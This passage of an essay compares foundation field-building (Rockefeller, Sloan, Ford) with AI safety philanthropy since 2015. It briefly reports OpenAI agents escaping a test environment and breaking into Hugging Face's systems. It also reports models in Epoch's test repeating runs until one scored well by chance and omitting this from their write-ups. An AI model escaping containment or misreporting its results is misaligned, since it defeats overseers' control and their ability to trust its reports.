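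Sloan also moved people between disciplines through a parallel program in computational molecular biology. With the US Department of Energy, it paid for scientists with strong mathematical skills to spend two years in a molecular biology laboratory. Each award was $100,000, including the university's overhead. The nine recipients in 1999 had doctorates in subjects such as applied physics, mathematics and mechanical engineering. Orly Alter, an applied physicist, joined a genetics group at Stanford to develop ways to analyze which genes are active across a whole genome.

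Sloan also gave $361,778 to a mathematics and computer science center at Rutgers University for three years of workshops, with tutorials to help the two sides understand each other. It spent only $9,015 on a study of whether students trained in the new subject were finding jobs. The same worry about jobs had kept Weaver out of biophysics in the 1930s.

Sloan continued to support both subjects through the Sloan Research Fellowships, which it has awarded to promising young scientists since the 1950s. In 2004 it gave 116 fellows $40,000 each over two years. Sixteen were in neuroscience and twelve in molecular biology, which had not been one of the program's six fields in 1999. Sloan could therefore stop funding centers and still support some of the people they had trained, though a fellowship of that size does not cover a center's staff or visitors.

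### The industry centers

Sloan's industry centers were university groups that each studied one industry, mainly by visiting companies and talking to the people who worked there. Berkeley's program on semiconductor manufacturing, one of the earliest, began in 1990. Others covered steel, finance, software, pharmaceuticals, and trucks and cars.

Sloan gave the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania grants for a center on financial institutions in 1993 and 1995, and another $1 million in 1999. By then more than 60 faculty members had taken part in the center's major studies, about 30 students had earned doctorates, and the researchers had produced six books and more than 200 papers and reports. This is a respectable output, though some of the faculty would surely have studied banks and insurers without Sloan's support.

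Carnegie Mellon's electricity center has a stronger claim to have affected policy. Its researchers showed how a few power companies could control a market. If a region cannot meet demand without one company's plants, that company can hold back some capacity and force the price up. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation reported that many people in the industry credited this work for new federal guidelines for electricity markets. The foundation was explaining why it was renewing the grant, so its report deserves some caution.

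The center's funding also raised a question about its independence, because the electricity industry had matched Sloan's first $1 million. In this case, industry money did not stop researchers from publishing a conclusion that some power companies must have disliked.

By 2004 Sloan was asking other donors to carry more of the cost of new centers.

| Center | Year of Sloan's first grant | Amount | Money from others |
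|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, airlines | 1999 | $2,000,000 | None listed with the grant |
| Carnegie Mellon, electricity | 2001 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 from industry |
| South Carolina, travel and tourism | 2004 | $400,000 | Matching funds expected from companies, government and the university |
| Kentucky, aluminum | 2004 | $295,000 | A much larger sum from industry and the university |
| Virginia Tech, forest products | 2004 | $100,000 | More than $600,000 from the university, the US Forest Service and industry |

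Sloan gave the three new centers of 2004 a total of $795,000, less than half of what it had given MIT for one center five years earlier. They needed so little from Sloan that they might well have opened without it. The university in Kentucky, for example, already housed two organizations for aluminum research.

Sloan also tried to turn the centers' researchers into a field. In 2004 it gave the University of Pittsburgh two grants totaling $485,500 to support a network with officers, annual meetings, prizes and working papers. More than 500 scholars belonged to it, including people who had left the centers or had never worked at one. A few researchers in cognitive science had set up their own society, and Sloan had helped pay for its meetings. In industry studies the foundation was paying for almost everything a scholarly society does, so it was less clear that the members would keep the network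 going themselves.

### Planning for the end

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation lists the programs it has closed on its website under "Completed Programs", on subjects from biosecurity to the chemistry of indoor air. The harm done by a closure depended largely on what the grantees had built.

Fellowship programs were the easiest to end. In 1999 Sloan closed one that had helped 790 doctoral students in economics and mathematics finish their dissertations since 1984, at a cost of $17.7 million, about $22,000 each. Later students lost a possible source of funding, but the last fellows could still finish their work, and no institution had to lay anyone off.

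The Census of Marine Life, an international attempt to record what lives in the oceans, had an end date set years in advance. Sloan first paid for nine conferences on whether the project was feasible. It funded a secretariat in 1999, when the fieldwork was still years away, and the organizers aimed to publish the census in 2010. This gave them time to find other support. By 2004 the project's database had attracted about $15 million from around the world, and its leaders planned for government agencies to maintain it after 2010. Sloan now lists the census as a completed program.

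A research center is harder to bring to an end than a census because its staff expect to keep working. The industry centers therefore had to look for money while still doing the research Sloan had paid for. In 2004 the foundation spent $32,000 on a workshop about how they could become financially sustainable. Roger Bohn organized it at UCSD, where he ran a center on the data storage industry that Sloan had helped start in 1998. Also in 2004, his center received $80,000 to set up twenty groups for people who used storage networks at work. The groups would give their members training and technical information, and the center hoped the income would help pay for its research.

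The Sloan Digital Sky Survey was an exception to this practice. Sloan gave $10 million in 1992 for a telescope and other equipment to map the sky, another $10 million in 1999 for five years of observations, and $5.4 million in 2004 for an extension. The survey is still one of the foundation's programs. Unlike the cognitive science program, it produced a single body of data that became more useful with each extension, and it carried the foundation's name.

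## AI safety philanthropy since 2015: which patterns recur

When Sloan chose cognitive science in the late 1970s, it passed over artificial intelligence, a field that took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the workshop, and that small grant is the most direct link between the older foundations and the technology that now worries AI safety funders.

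John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth, wanted to gather people who were trying to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. He, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 for two months. Weaver had co-written a book with Shannon but was cautious about the proposal, and left the decision to Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research. Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *A Roomful of Brains*. He told McCarthy in November 1955 that the new field was "still difficult to grasp very clearly" and justified only "a modest gamble". The offer was slightly more than Weaver had paid for one year of a typical biology project in the 1930s, when prices were much lower.

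By McCarthy's account, the workshop was a disappointment. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he recalled that the money came through in December, when most people already had plans for the summer. Participants came at different times and for short periods, and there was "no real joint work". Those who already studied machine intelligence kept to their own approaches, and the others did not take up the subject. He doubted that the group had spent the whole grant.

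McCarthy thought the name "artificial intelligence" had mattered more than the workshop itself. He and Shannon had recently solicited papers for a collection with a deliberately modest title, and he found many of them pedestrian, so he chose a name for the workshop that made the goal plain. When he and Minsky proposed a laboratory at MIT in 1958, Jerome Wiesner, who later helped shape MacArthur's security fellowships, was enthusiastic. *Conjoined Twins*, a history of the field's early years, describes the name as a brand that helped researchers at a few elite institutions win support. Four workshop attendees later founded the three leading American centers, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

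The Rockefeller Foundation deserves little credit for this. McCarthy chose the subject, the name and the people, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had begun working on reasoning programs before the Dartmouth workshop. The workshop was also the high point of the foundation's funding for computer science, because military and corporate funders soon took over.

### What Open Philanthropy took from history

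Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI a major priority in 2016. Its staff had been studying the history of philanthropy, but mostly not the programs of Weaver, Ford and Sloan. Muehlhauser's *New Report on Early Field Growth* (2017) lists his eight cases: bioethics, geriatrics, the speculative technologies of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, and the movements for free markets, conservative legal ideas, the environment and animals. The Rockefeller Foundation appears in the full study as an early funder of bioethics, and Ford as a funder of liberal legal organizations. The histories that Coefficient Giving commissioned from other scholars deal mainly with laws, public programs and think tanks.

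There is no evidence here that AI safety funders modeled their work on the three older programs. Any similarities more likely arose because the funders had similar tools and faced similar problems.

Two of Muehlhauser's cases, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, are warnings. Cryonics is preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build almost anything atom by atom. Muehlhauser found that advocates of both sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and disparaged scientists in neighboring fields. According to one cryonicist, cryobiologists responded by keeping cryonics supporters out of their professional societies. Muehlhauser was very unsure how much these quarrels mattered, since the ideas may simply have been infeasible. But the warning was relevant to AI safety advocates,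 who had to recruit from the field whose products they warned about.

The conservative legal movement was a success. Henry Manne, a law professor, organized economics courses for other law professors and for judges, and by 1990 some 40 percent of federal judges had attended one. The John M. Olin Foundation learned about law and economics from Manne and paid for programs at elite law schools, which put pressure on rival schools to follow. The political scientist Steven Teles, on whose history Muehlhauser relied, credits the donors with making many bets and learning from the results. He also warns against copying their organizations, which they designed to address weaknesses particular to American conservatism. Muehlhauser wanted to spend less than ten hours on this case, so his study supports only rough lessons.

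Open Philanthropy cited the Rockefeller Foundation in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", but for its work in agriculture. The essay's argument is based on expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a grant with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is worth as much as one certain to prevent 500. A funder can therefore accept many failures if a few successes are large enough. The essay's first example is the Green Revolution, the rise in crop yields that followed Rockefeller-funded research and that many people credit with saving a billion lives. Coefficient Giving later repeated the example in its account of what it had learned from history.

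The Green Revolution grew out of Rockefeller's agricultural program, so it offers little evidence about how to build an academic field. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its examples might suffer from survivorship bias, but noted that they came from a fairly short list of prominent donors. This only partly answers the concern, because each donor may have backed many other projects that are now forgotten.

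According to the essay, Open Philanthropy also wanted as few people as possible to set strategy, ideally one well-informed officer for each cause, and preferred to support strong leaders with few conditions. Wickliffe Rose would have agreed with most of this. At the time, though, Cari Tuna, one of the main donors, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the organization, still both had to approve every grant.

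The closest precedent for what Open Philanthropy did next was the Center for Global Development, a think tank that studies how rich countries' policies affect the world's poor. Karnofsky (2016), in *History of Philanthropy Case Study*, summarized Benjamin Soskis's research on the center. The philanthropist Ed Scott had the idea for it and recruited Nancy Birdsall to lead it. In 2001 he committed $25 million over five years with few conditions. One staff member told Soskis that good people would not leave a secure job for an employer that might run out of money in two years. The center also started at a good time and had an able leader, so the size of the pledge is only one possible reason for its success.

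### Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley

On August 29, 2016, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, announced a grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy to support its launch (CHAI, 2016). One of its first subjects was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer what people want from what they do.

Its director, Stuart Russell, co-wrote one of the most widely used textbooks on artificial intelligence. Open Philanthropy considered him more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of his seniority that it knew of, which also means there were few candidates for the job. Russell began with seven collaborators at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. Six were computer scientists and one, Tom Griffiths, was a psychologist.

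Another reason Open Philanthropy gave for funding a center was its impression, from an unfinished study of other fields, that new academic centers were "a very common part of successful philanthropic efforts" to build fields. That is weak evidence unless centers are less common in unsuccessful efforts, and foundations fund centers so often that one would expect to find them in both. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would establish safety as part of machine learning, which is roughly the opposite of what the advocates of cryonics had done.

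The grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Russell thought the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He already had roughly $2.1 million from the Future of Life Institute, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Leverhulme Trust, but he had committed most of it or soon would. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million. Open Philanthropy did not wait for the result because competition for the foundation's money was strong and early long-term funding would help Russell recruit.

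There is unusually good evidence of what would have happened without this grant. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a center of this kind without substantial new money, and it knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. The grant therefore probably created the center, or at least made it open sooner. It had less effect on whether the founders worked on the subject, since they already held university posts and Russell had funding for his own group.

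Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast, giving a 50 percent chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers. Such a forecast is easy to check, but it covers growth and reputation, not whether the research made AI systems any safer. Gaither similarly praised the Stanford center for its good will.

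Two more grants followed. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records one of $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a five-year renewal of $11,955,246, more than double the first grant. The three grants total about $17.7 million. Good Ventures is the foundation of Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

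### Jason Matheny's center at Georgetown

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant, giving Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that would advise the American government, initially on AI and national security. Ford's first grant to Harvard's security program in 1973 was $3 million, or about $17 million in 2019 prices, so CSET started with roughly three times as much.

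The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the American intelligence services. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), people in defense and intelligence whom the funder consulted respected him and considered him well informed. He also shared the funder's interest in doing as much good as possible for a given cost. His team included a former CIA China specialist, a former federal appeals judge and a data scientist who had worked at the Department of Homeland Security. The director of strategy, Helen Toner, had worked at Open Philanthropy.

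Muehlhauser, who had written the study of early fields, investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. The organization worried that too little was known about advanced AI for anyone to give useful advice, and that drawing attention to the subject might lead to premature regulation. It also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He went to the White House in 2021. Open Philanthropy had given the center $8 million that January, and in August it gave another $38.92 million over three years. The center may have depended less on its founder than the funder had feared, or the funder may have come to value it for other reasons.

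These grants from Open Philanthropy to CSET total about $102 million. A second donor, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, committed about a twentieth as much, $5 million over five years for a project on AI and cybersecurity, according to CSET. Harvard's center relied on Ford almost as heavily at first, but Ford endowed it after four years, whereas the published grants to CSET are for a limited number of years.

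### The largest funders in late 2026

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders as of November 1. The eight largest appear below. Many of the figures are estimates, and the staff numbers cover only people who work on AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
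| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | No annual total | $100 million | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | 1 |

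AI safety relies on its main funder about as much as nuclear security relied on MacArthur, which provided 45 to 60 percent of that field's private money before it left the field. Coefficient accounts for about 72 percent of the 2025 AI safety giving that Manifund counts, and about 54 percent of what Manifund expects for 2026. Manifund counts some money twice, because a few of these funders give through others.

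The billion-dollar figure may be too high, since it covers catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. That would leave about $1 billion for everything else, including farm animal welfare and scientific research. Coefficient's public database lists about $287 million for 2026 in the two funds that Manifund counts as AI safety. Manifund also identifies three large grants missing from the database, worth at least $240 million together, which brings the documented total to around $527 million.

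Some of the other funders that the table lists separately also share a donor with Coefficient. Moskovitz and Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money, and in 2026 Moskovitz became the second donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had financed alone. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the fund recommended in its main round. He also planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. If he changed his mind about AI safety, three of the eight funders would lose money. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily invested in AI, so a fall in the value of AI companies could hurt several funders at once.

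### Fellowships and open calls

A Rockefeller or Ford fellow usually spent a year or two in training. AI safety has several fellowship programs, and The Counterfactual names MATS, Pivotal and ERA as the obvious ones to expand but argues that expanding existing programs will not be enough. Funders also make much smaller and faster awards to individuals. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million by November 2026, an average of about $7,200. It decides on grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average, and in about twelve days on grants of up to $200,000 for people who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity full time.

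In September 2026 Coefficient handed its program for career changes to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it. Coefficient had already given BlueDot $25.6 million over three years. The Rockefeller trustees also had an outside body choose fellows, because they knew too little science to do it themselves. Coefficient has many specialists, and may instead have had too many small applications.

Open calls combine active and responsive grantmaking, because the funder picks the subject and then waits for proposals. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million, with help from Macroscopic, for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do to make AI safer. Most grants would be between $100,000 and $2 million, and an applicant with a project in mind should need less than an hour to apply.

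Through *Project Tailwind*, which began in September 2026, Coefficient Giving is looking for founders rather than projects to fund. It has drawn up a list of organizations it would like them to start. It offers $200,000 to $2 million at the earliest stage and could give $200 million or more to organizations that are ready to grow. Weaver also looked for people to do work he had in mind, but most of those he found already worked at universities.

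The calls could also help funders judge whether their grants caused the results credited to them. One small competition, run by grantmaking.ai with $1 million, funded 33 of 581 applications. If funders followed the best rejected applicants for a few years and found that most had gone into AI safety anyway, the grants probably changed little. The same comparison would have helped in judging Weaver's and Ford's programs, and AI safety funders can still plan for it while the applicants are easy to find.

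### Leaders, hosts and recruits

Russell and Matheny fit an old pattern in which someone with a reputation in an established field goes on to lead a center in a new one. Paul Doty, the biochemist who started Harvard's security program, was an earlier example. Coefficient still funds such leaders, and in 2026 it gave $10 million for an institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, is setting up. But BlueDot's grants and Project Tailwind are also meant for people with no such reputation, and the field as a whole relies less on eminent leaders than its first large centers did.

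Universities are also less central than they were in the older programs. Some of Coefficient's largest recent grants went to Redwood Research, an independent nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Coefficient gave Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025 and then committed another sum of more than $70 million over two years. Either amount is at least twice the total of the funder's first three grants to CHAI.

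Ford hoped its university centers would have experts ready when someone needed them, and an independent group can still do this. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside nonprofits, Redwood and METR, to investigate. TNW reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked at OpenAI for six days. This is a clearer example of usefulness than most academic centers can offer after so short a time, but OpenAI decided whom to invite, and another group might have done the job if Redwood had not existed.

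CHAI recruited mainly within computer science, while CSET drew on intelligence, law, data science and the study of China, which makes its recruitment closer to that of area studies. In the wider field, funding for career changes serves much the same purpose as Weaver's fellowships for physicists who wanted to learn biology. AI safety is easier to move into than biophysics was in the 1930s because it has jobs to offer, but whether those jobs last depends on a small number of donors.

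### A name and a circle of advisers

No funder has named AI safety the way Ford named the behavioral sciences, a label Gordon Allport did not love but considered useful. Researchers were already using "AI safety" when Open Philanthropy entered the field, and funders now use different labels. Open Philanthropy wrote of "potential risks from advanced AI", and Coefficient's main fund for the subject is called Navigating Transformative AI. The OpenAI Foundation prefers "AI resilience", and Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mostly supports academics, calls its program the Science of Trustworthy AI. An applicant can easily describe the same project as resilience for one funder and trustworthiness for another.

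Funders' reliance on small groups of advisers is a more worrying similarity. Philip Mosely advised the funders of Soviet studies while he ran one of the centers they paid for, and George Miller advised several funders of cognitive science. In its 2016 essay, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its officers were sometimes friends with the people best suited to be advisers and grantees. It promised to disclose such connections to decision-makers and to look for opposing views, but thought that avoiding these grants altogether would make it miss some of its best opportunities.

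The circle has since grown, but its members still overlap. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund set up a panel of nine outside organizations to comment on disputed grants. Four are named, including CHAI and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the same fund among FAR.AI's main supporters, along with Coefficient and CSET. CSET, itself a Coefficient grantee, now funds others. The fund's managers say the panel has no power to approve or block a grant. Even so, an organization that comments on others' proposals while receiving money from the same fund is in a position similar to Mosely's.

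Coefficient has become harder to describe as a few officers trusted by one donor. It has 43 people on AI-focused grant teams, far more than Weaver ever had. Some smaller funders rely on fewer people. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give $40 million in 2026 with about one full-time employee.

### The cases side by side

The table below compares the main cases. Under "new name", "partly" means a funder spread a name others had already introduced, or introduced one after most of the work had begun. Under "fellowships", "partly" means a center supported students or visitors without a large separate program.

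| Case | Established leader | University host | Fellowships | Recruits from other disciplines | New name | One main funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Rockefeller biology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Area studies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Ford behavioral sciences | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
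| Security centers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sloan cognitive science | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| CHAI | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| CSET | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI safety as a whole, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Several entries are debatable. Shannon was eminent in 1956, but McCarthy, who organized the workshop, was not. The Stanford behavioral sciences center was on university land but did not belong to the university. The security centers had one main funder at a time, first Ford and later MacArthur.

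CHAI and CSET most resemble the security centers Ford funded in the 1970s. The wider field is less like any single precedent, mainly because so much of its work now happens outside universities.

The common features don't guarantee success. Yale's Institute of Human Relations had nearly all of them and still produced little interdisciplinary work in its early years. Its money went straight to the departments, whereas Russell and Matheny ran their own centers. That difference may matter more than any of the features in the table.

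## Where the comparison with AI safety fails

Warren Weaver, Bernard Berelson and McGeorge Bundy could assume that the people they trained would have decades to use their training. AI safety funders can't be sure of that. They also work alongside companies that are far richer than they are and own the systems their grantees want to study.

### Forecasts of automated research

A student who begins a doctorate in the fall of 2026 will probably finish in 2031 or 2032. Some forecasters expect AI to be doing most AI research well before then. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts that AI will probably overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By its definition, this happens when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers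 working without AI. People might still be useful after that, since the definition does not compare AI alone with AI and people together.

The forecasters changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, one of the two nonprofits that OpenAI called in after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

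Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level. They then use several methods to estimate when AI will cross their threshold.

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
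| Extending the trend in how much AI speeds up software research as models improve | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how many research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the trend in people's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The dates are fairly close together, but they are less independent than they look because several of the methods use evidence from Anthropic. The earliest date is also the least certain. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November 2026 below 4 percent. Either the measurement or the model could be wrong, and the group looked for mistakes in its model without reaching a firm conclusion. METR's estimate is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and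 falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested automated research more directly. It gave two models 3,000 hours each on specialized processors to invent a better way of training language models, then compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not help. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance. Sol's write-up left this out and Fable's mentioned it only in passing, so the researchers had to check every result themselves.

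AI agents also fell short in other tests. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

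These findings are compatible with METR's. AI can speed up a laboratory by writing code and running experiments while people still choose the problems and check the answers. Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. The disagreement is about how quickly AI will learn to do the work that people still do. Epoch's main test used models that their makers have since replaced, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast". METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, so funders may not get a clear warning. 2027 is plausible enough to plan for, but the evidence is too thin to rule out a much later date.

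If a funder thinks there is an even chance that AI will take over most research before a new doctoral student graduates, the doctorate loses up to half its expected value, while a six-month fellowship loses very little. Endowments lose the most because they pay out slowly. At 5 percent a year, a $100 million endowment supports $10 million of work in two years, while a $100 million grant spent over the same period could support ten times as much. Ford's endowment of the Harvard security center made sense partly because Bundy did not need results by a particular date.

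The older programs sometimes moved quickly, as with the army's wartime language courses and Linus Pauling's move into hemoglobin research. The people involved already had useful skills or an urgent reason to learn, so these cases remain good precedents for retraining, much better ones than the fellowships that led to a Nobel prize only after a long wait.

Coefficient Giving is planning for both short and long timelines. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a team that works on what to do if AI transforms the world within a few years, while other teams spread their grants across different possible dates for that change. The head of its AI grantmaking thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if progress were slow.

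### Research inside AI companies

In the 1930s a foundation could put a scarce machine in a university, as the Rockefeller Foundation did with Wisconsin's ultracentrifuge. An AI safety funder can buy computing time for a university, but it cannot buy a model that a company has not released. AI companies own the strongest models and do much of the research on making them safe.

METR learned a good deal at Anthropic, but it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which findings depended on redacted material. But other researchers can't check much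 of the reasoning, and even METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret what they had seen.

Area studies is a better precedent than biology for research without direct access to the subject. Scholars who could not visit the Soviet Union still learned a good deal from newspapers, microfilm and interviews with refugees. AI researchers outside the companies can also do useful work with what is publicly available. Epoch's test of automated research used public models and cost thousands of dollars in computing time, which a small grant could cover.

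Soviet officials could not edit Harvard's refugee interviews before publication, but an AI company can choose its visitors and decide what they may print, and it may be the only source of the evidence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for its stock market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will not slow its own development unless the rest of the industry does the same. Regular access would bring evaluators closer to the position of the Sloan industry researchers, who visited companies and talked to their staff, though those researchers could usually turn to a competitor if one company refused.

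Companies also compete with nonprofits for people. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for enough money to pay salaries that can attract top talent. It also thinks that many people at the leading AI companies could do more good by leaving to start their own projects. During the Depression, Weaver faced much less competition for physicists who wanted to try biology. An AI safety funder that trains a capable researcher may soon lose them to a company, although they may keep working on safety there.

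### The spending gap

Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. The billion-dollar figure excludes grants for preventing pandemics, because Coefficient counts biosecurity separately. Like the Rockefeller boards' appropriations, though, these commitments may take years to pay out.

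The thirteen funders on Manifund's list expect to give a total of about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, though Manifund counts some of this money twice. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives four large technology companies' latest plans for spending on capital goods, such as data centers and the chips inside them.

| Spender | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
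| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| All four companies | $720–740 billion |
| Thirteen AI safety funders | About $1.85 billion |

The companies plan to spend nearly $400 for every dollar that the funders expect to give. In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, or about $2.3 billion a day, so a year of AI safety philanthropy would cover less than one day of their spending. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counts five companies and puts their spending for the year at up to $828 billion. Neither total is complete. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic, which is not among Fitzgerald's four, has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power over an unspecified number of years.

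Weaver's budget was a large share of American research money in 1932, and he could influence what many biologists worked on. No AI safety funder has that kind of influence over AI research.

Comparing philanthropic spending with AI companies' capital spending exaggerates the funders' weakness. Data centers also run ordinary business software, and a safety researcher needs only a small part of what it costs to serve hundreds of millions of customers. A more useful comparison would be with what the companies spend on safety research, which their capital budgets do not show. Among organizations independent of the companies, a funder that can give $1 billion in a year probably has as much influence as Weaver had in biophysics.

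A small field can matter beside a large industry, as it did in nuclear security. Foundations gave that field only about $50 million a year before MacArthur left, a tiny fraction of what governments spent on weapons, yet foundation-funded experts helped shape the Nunn-Lugar program. AI safety funders expect to give about 37 times that $50 million in 2026, without adjusting for inflation.

Money was scarce in most of the older fields, but Coefficient is now limited mainly by staff time. It also thinks AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them. The Rockefeller Foundation could start a new line of research by paying for an instrument and an assistant. Giving several times as much to AI safety would achieve less if the same few hundred people had to spend it.

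### Preventing harm without speeding up AI

The older foundations usually paid for research or training, and they could count the resulting papers, degrees and specialists. AI safety funders want to prevent a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. If none happens, the grants may have helped, or the danger may have been smaller than the funders thought. Even a catastrophe would not show that the grants were useless, since they might have delayed it.

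Security studies had the same problem, so that comparison holds up well. MacArthur's evaluators could not observe what governments would have done without the foundation's grants. A funder in this position has to judge intermediate results, such as whether officials used an idea or whether a technique worked in a test. Rockefeller's agricultural program is also a partial precedent. It aimed to reduce hunger, but its staff could measure the wheat harvest.

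AI safety research also carries a risk that was less common in the older programs. Work meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable or more profitable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop the method, and companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots.

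METR's assessment raised a similar problem. Anthropic said its redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company has a commercial interest in secrecy, but the explanation is credible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could also help a competitor speed up its own. Thorough outside checking of a safety report therefore conflicts with keeping dangerous knowledge from spreading.

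A failed Ford area program usually just wasted money and a few years of people's time, but an AI safety grant can also speed up dangerous work. This weakens Open Philanthropy's argument for "hits-based giving". Suppose a grant has a 10 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 10 units. If it also has a 20 percent chance of causing 40 units of harm by speeding up dangerous work, the expected harm is 8 units and the expected value falls to 2. These numbers are only illustrative, but a funder cannot ignore its failures if some of them do damage.

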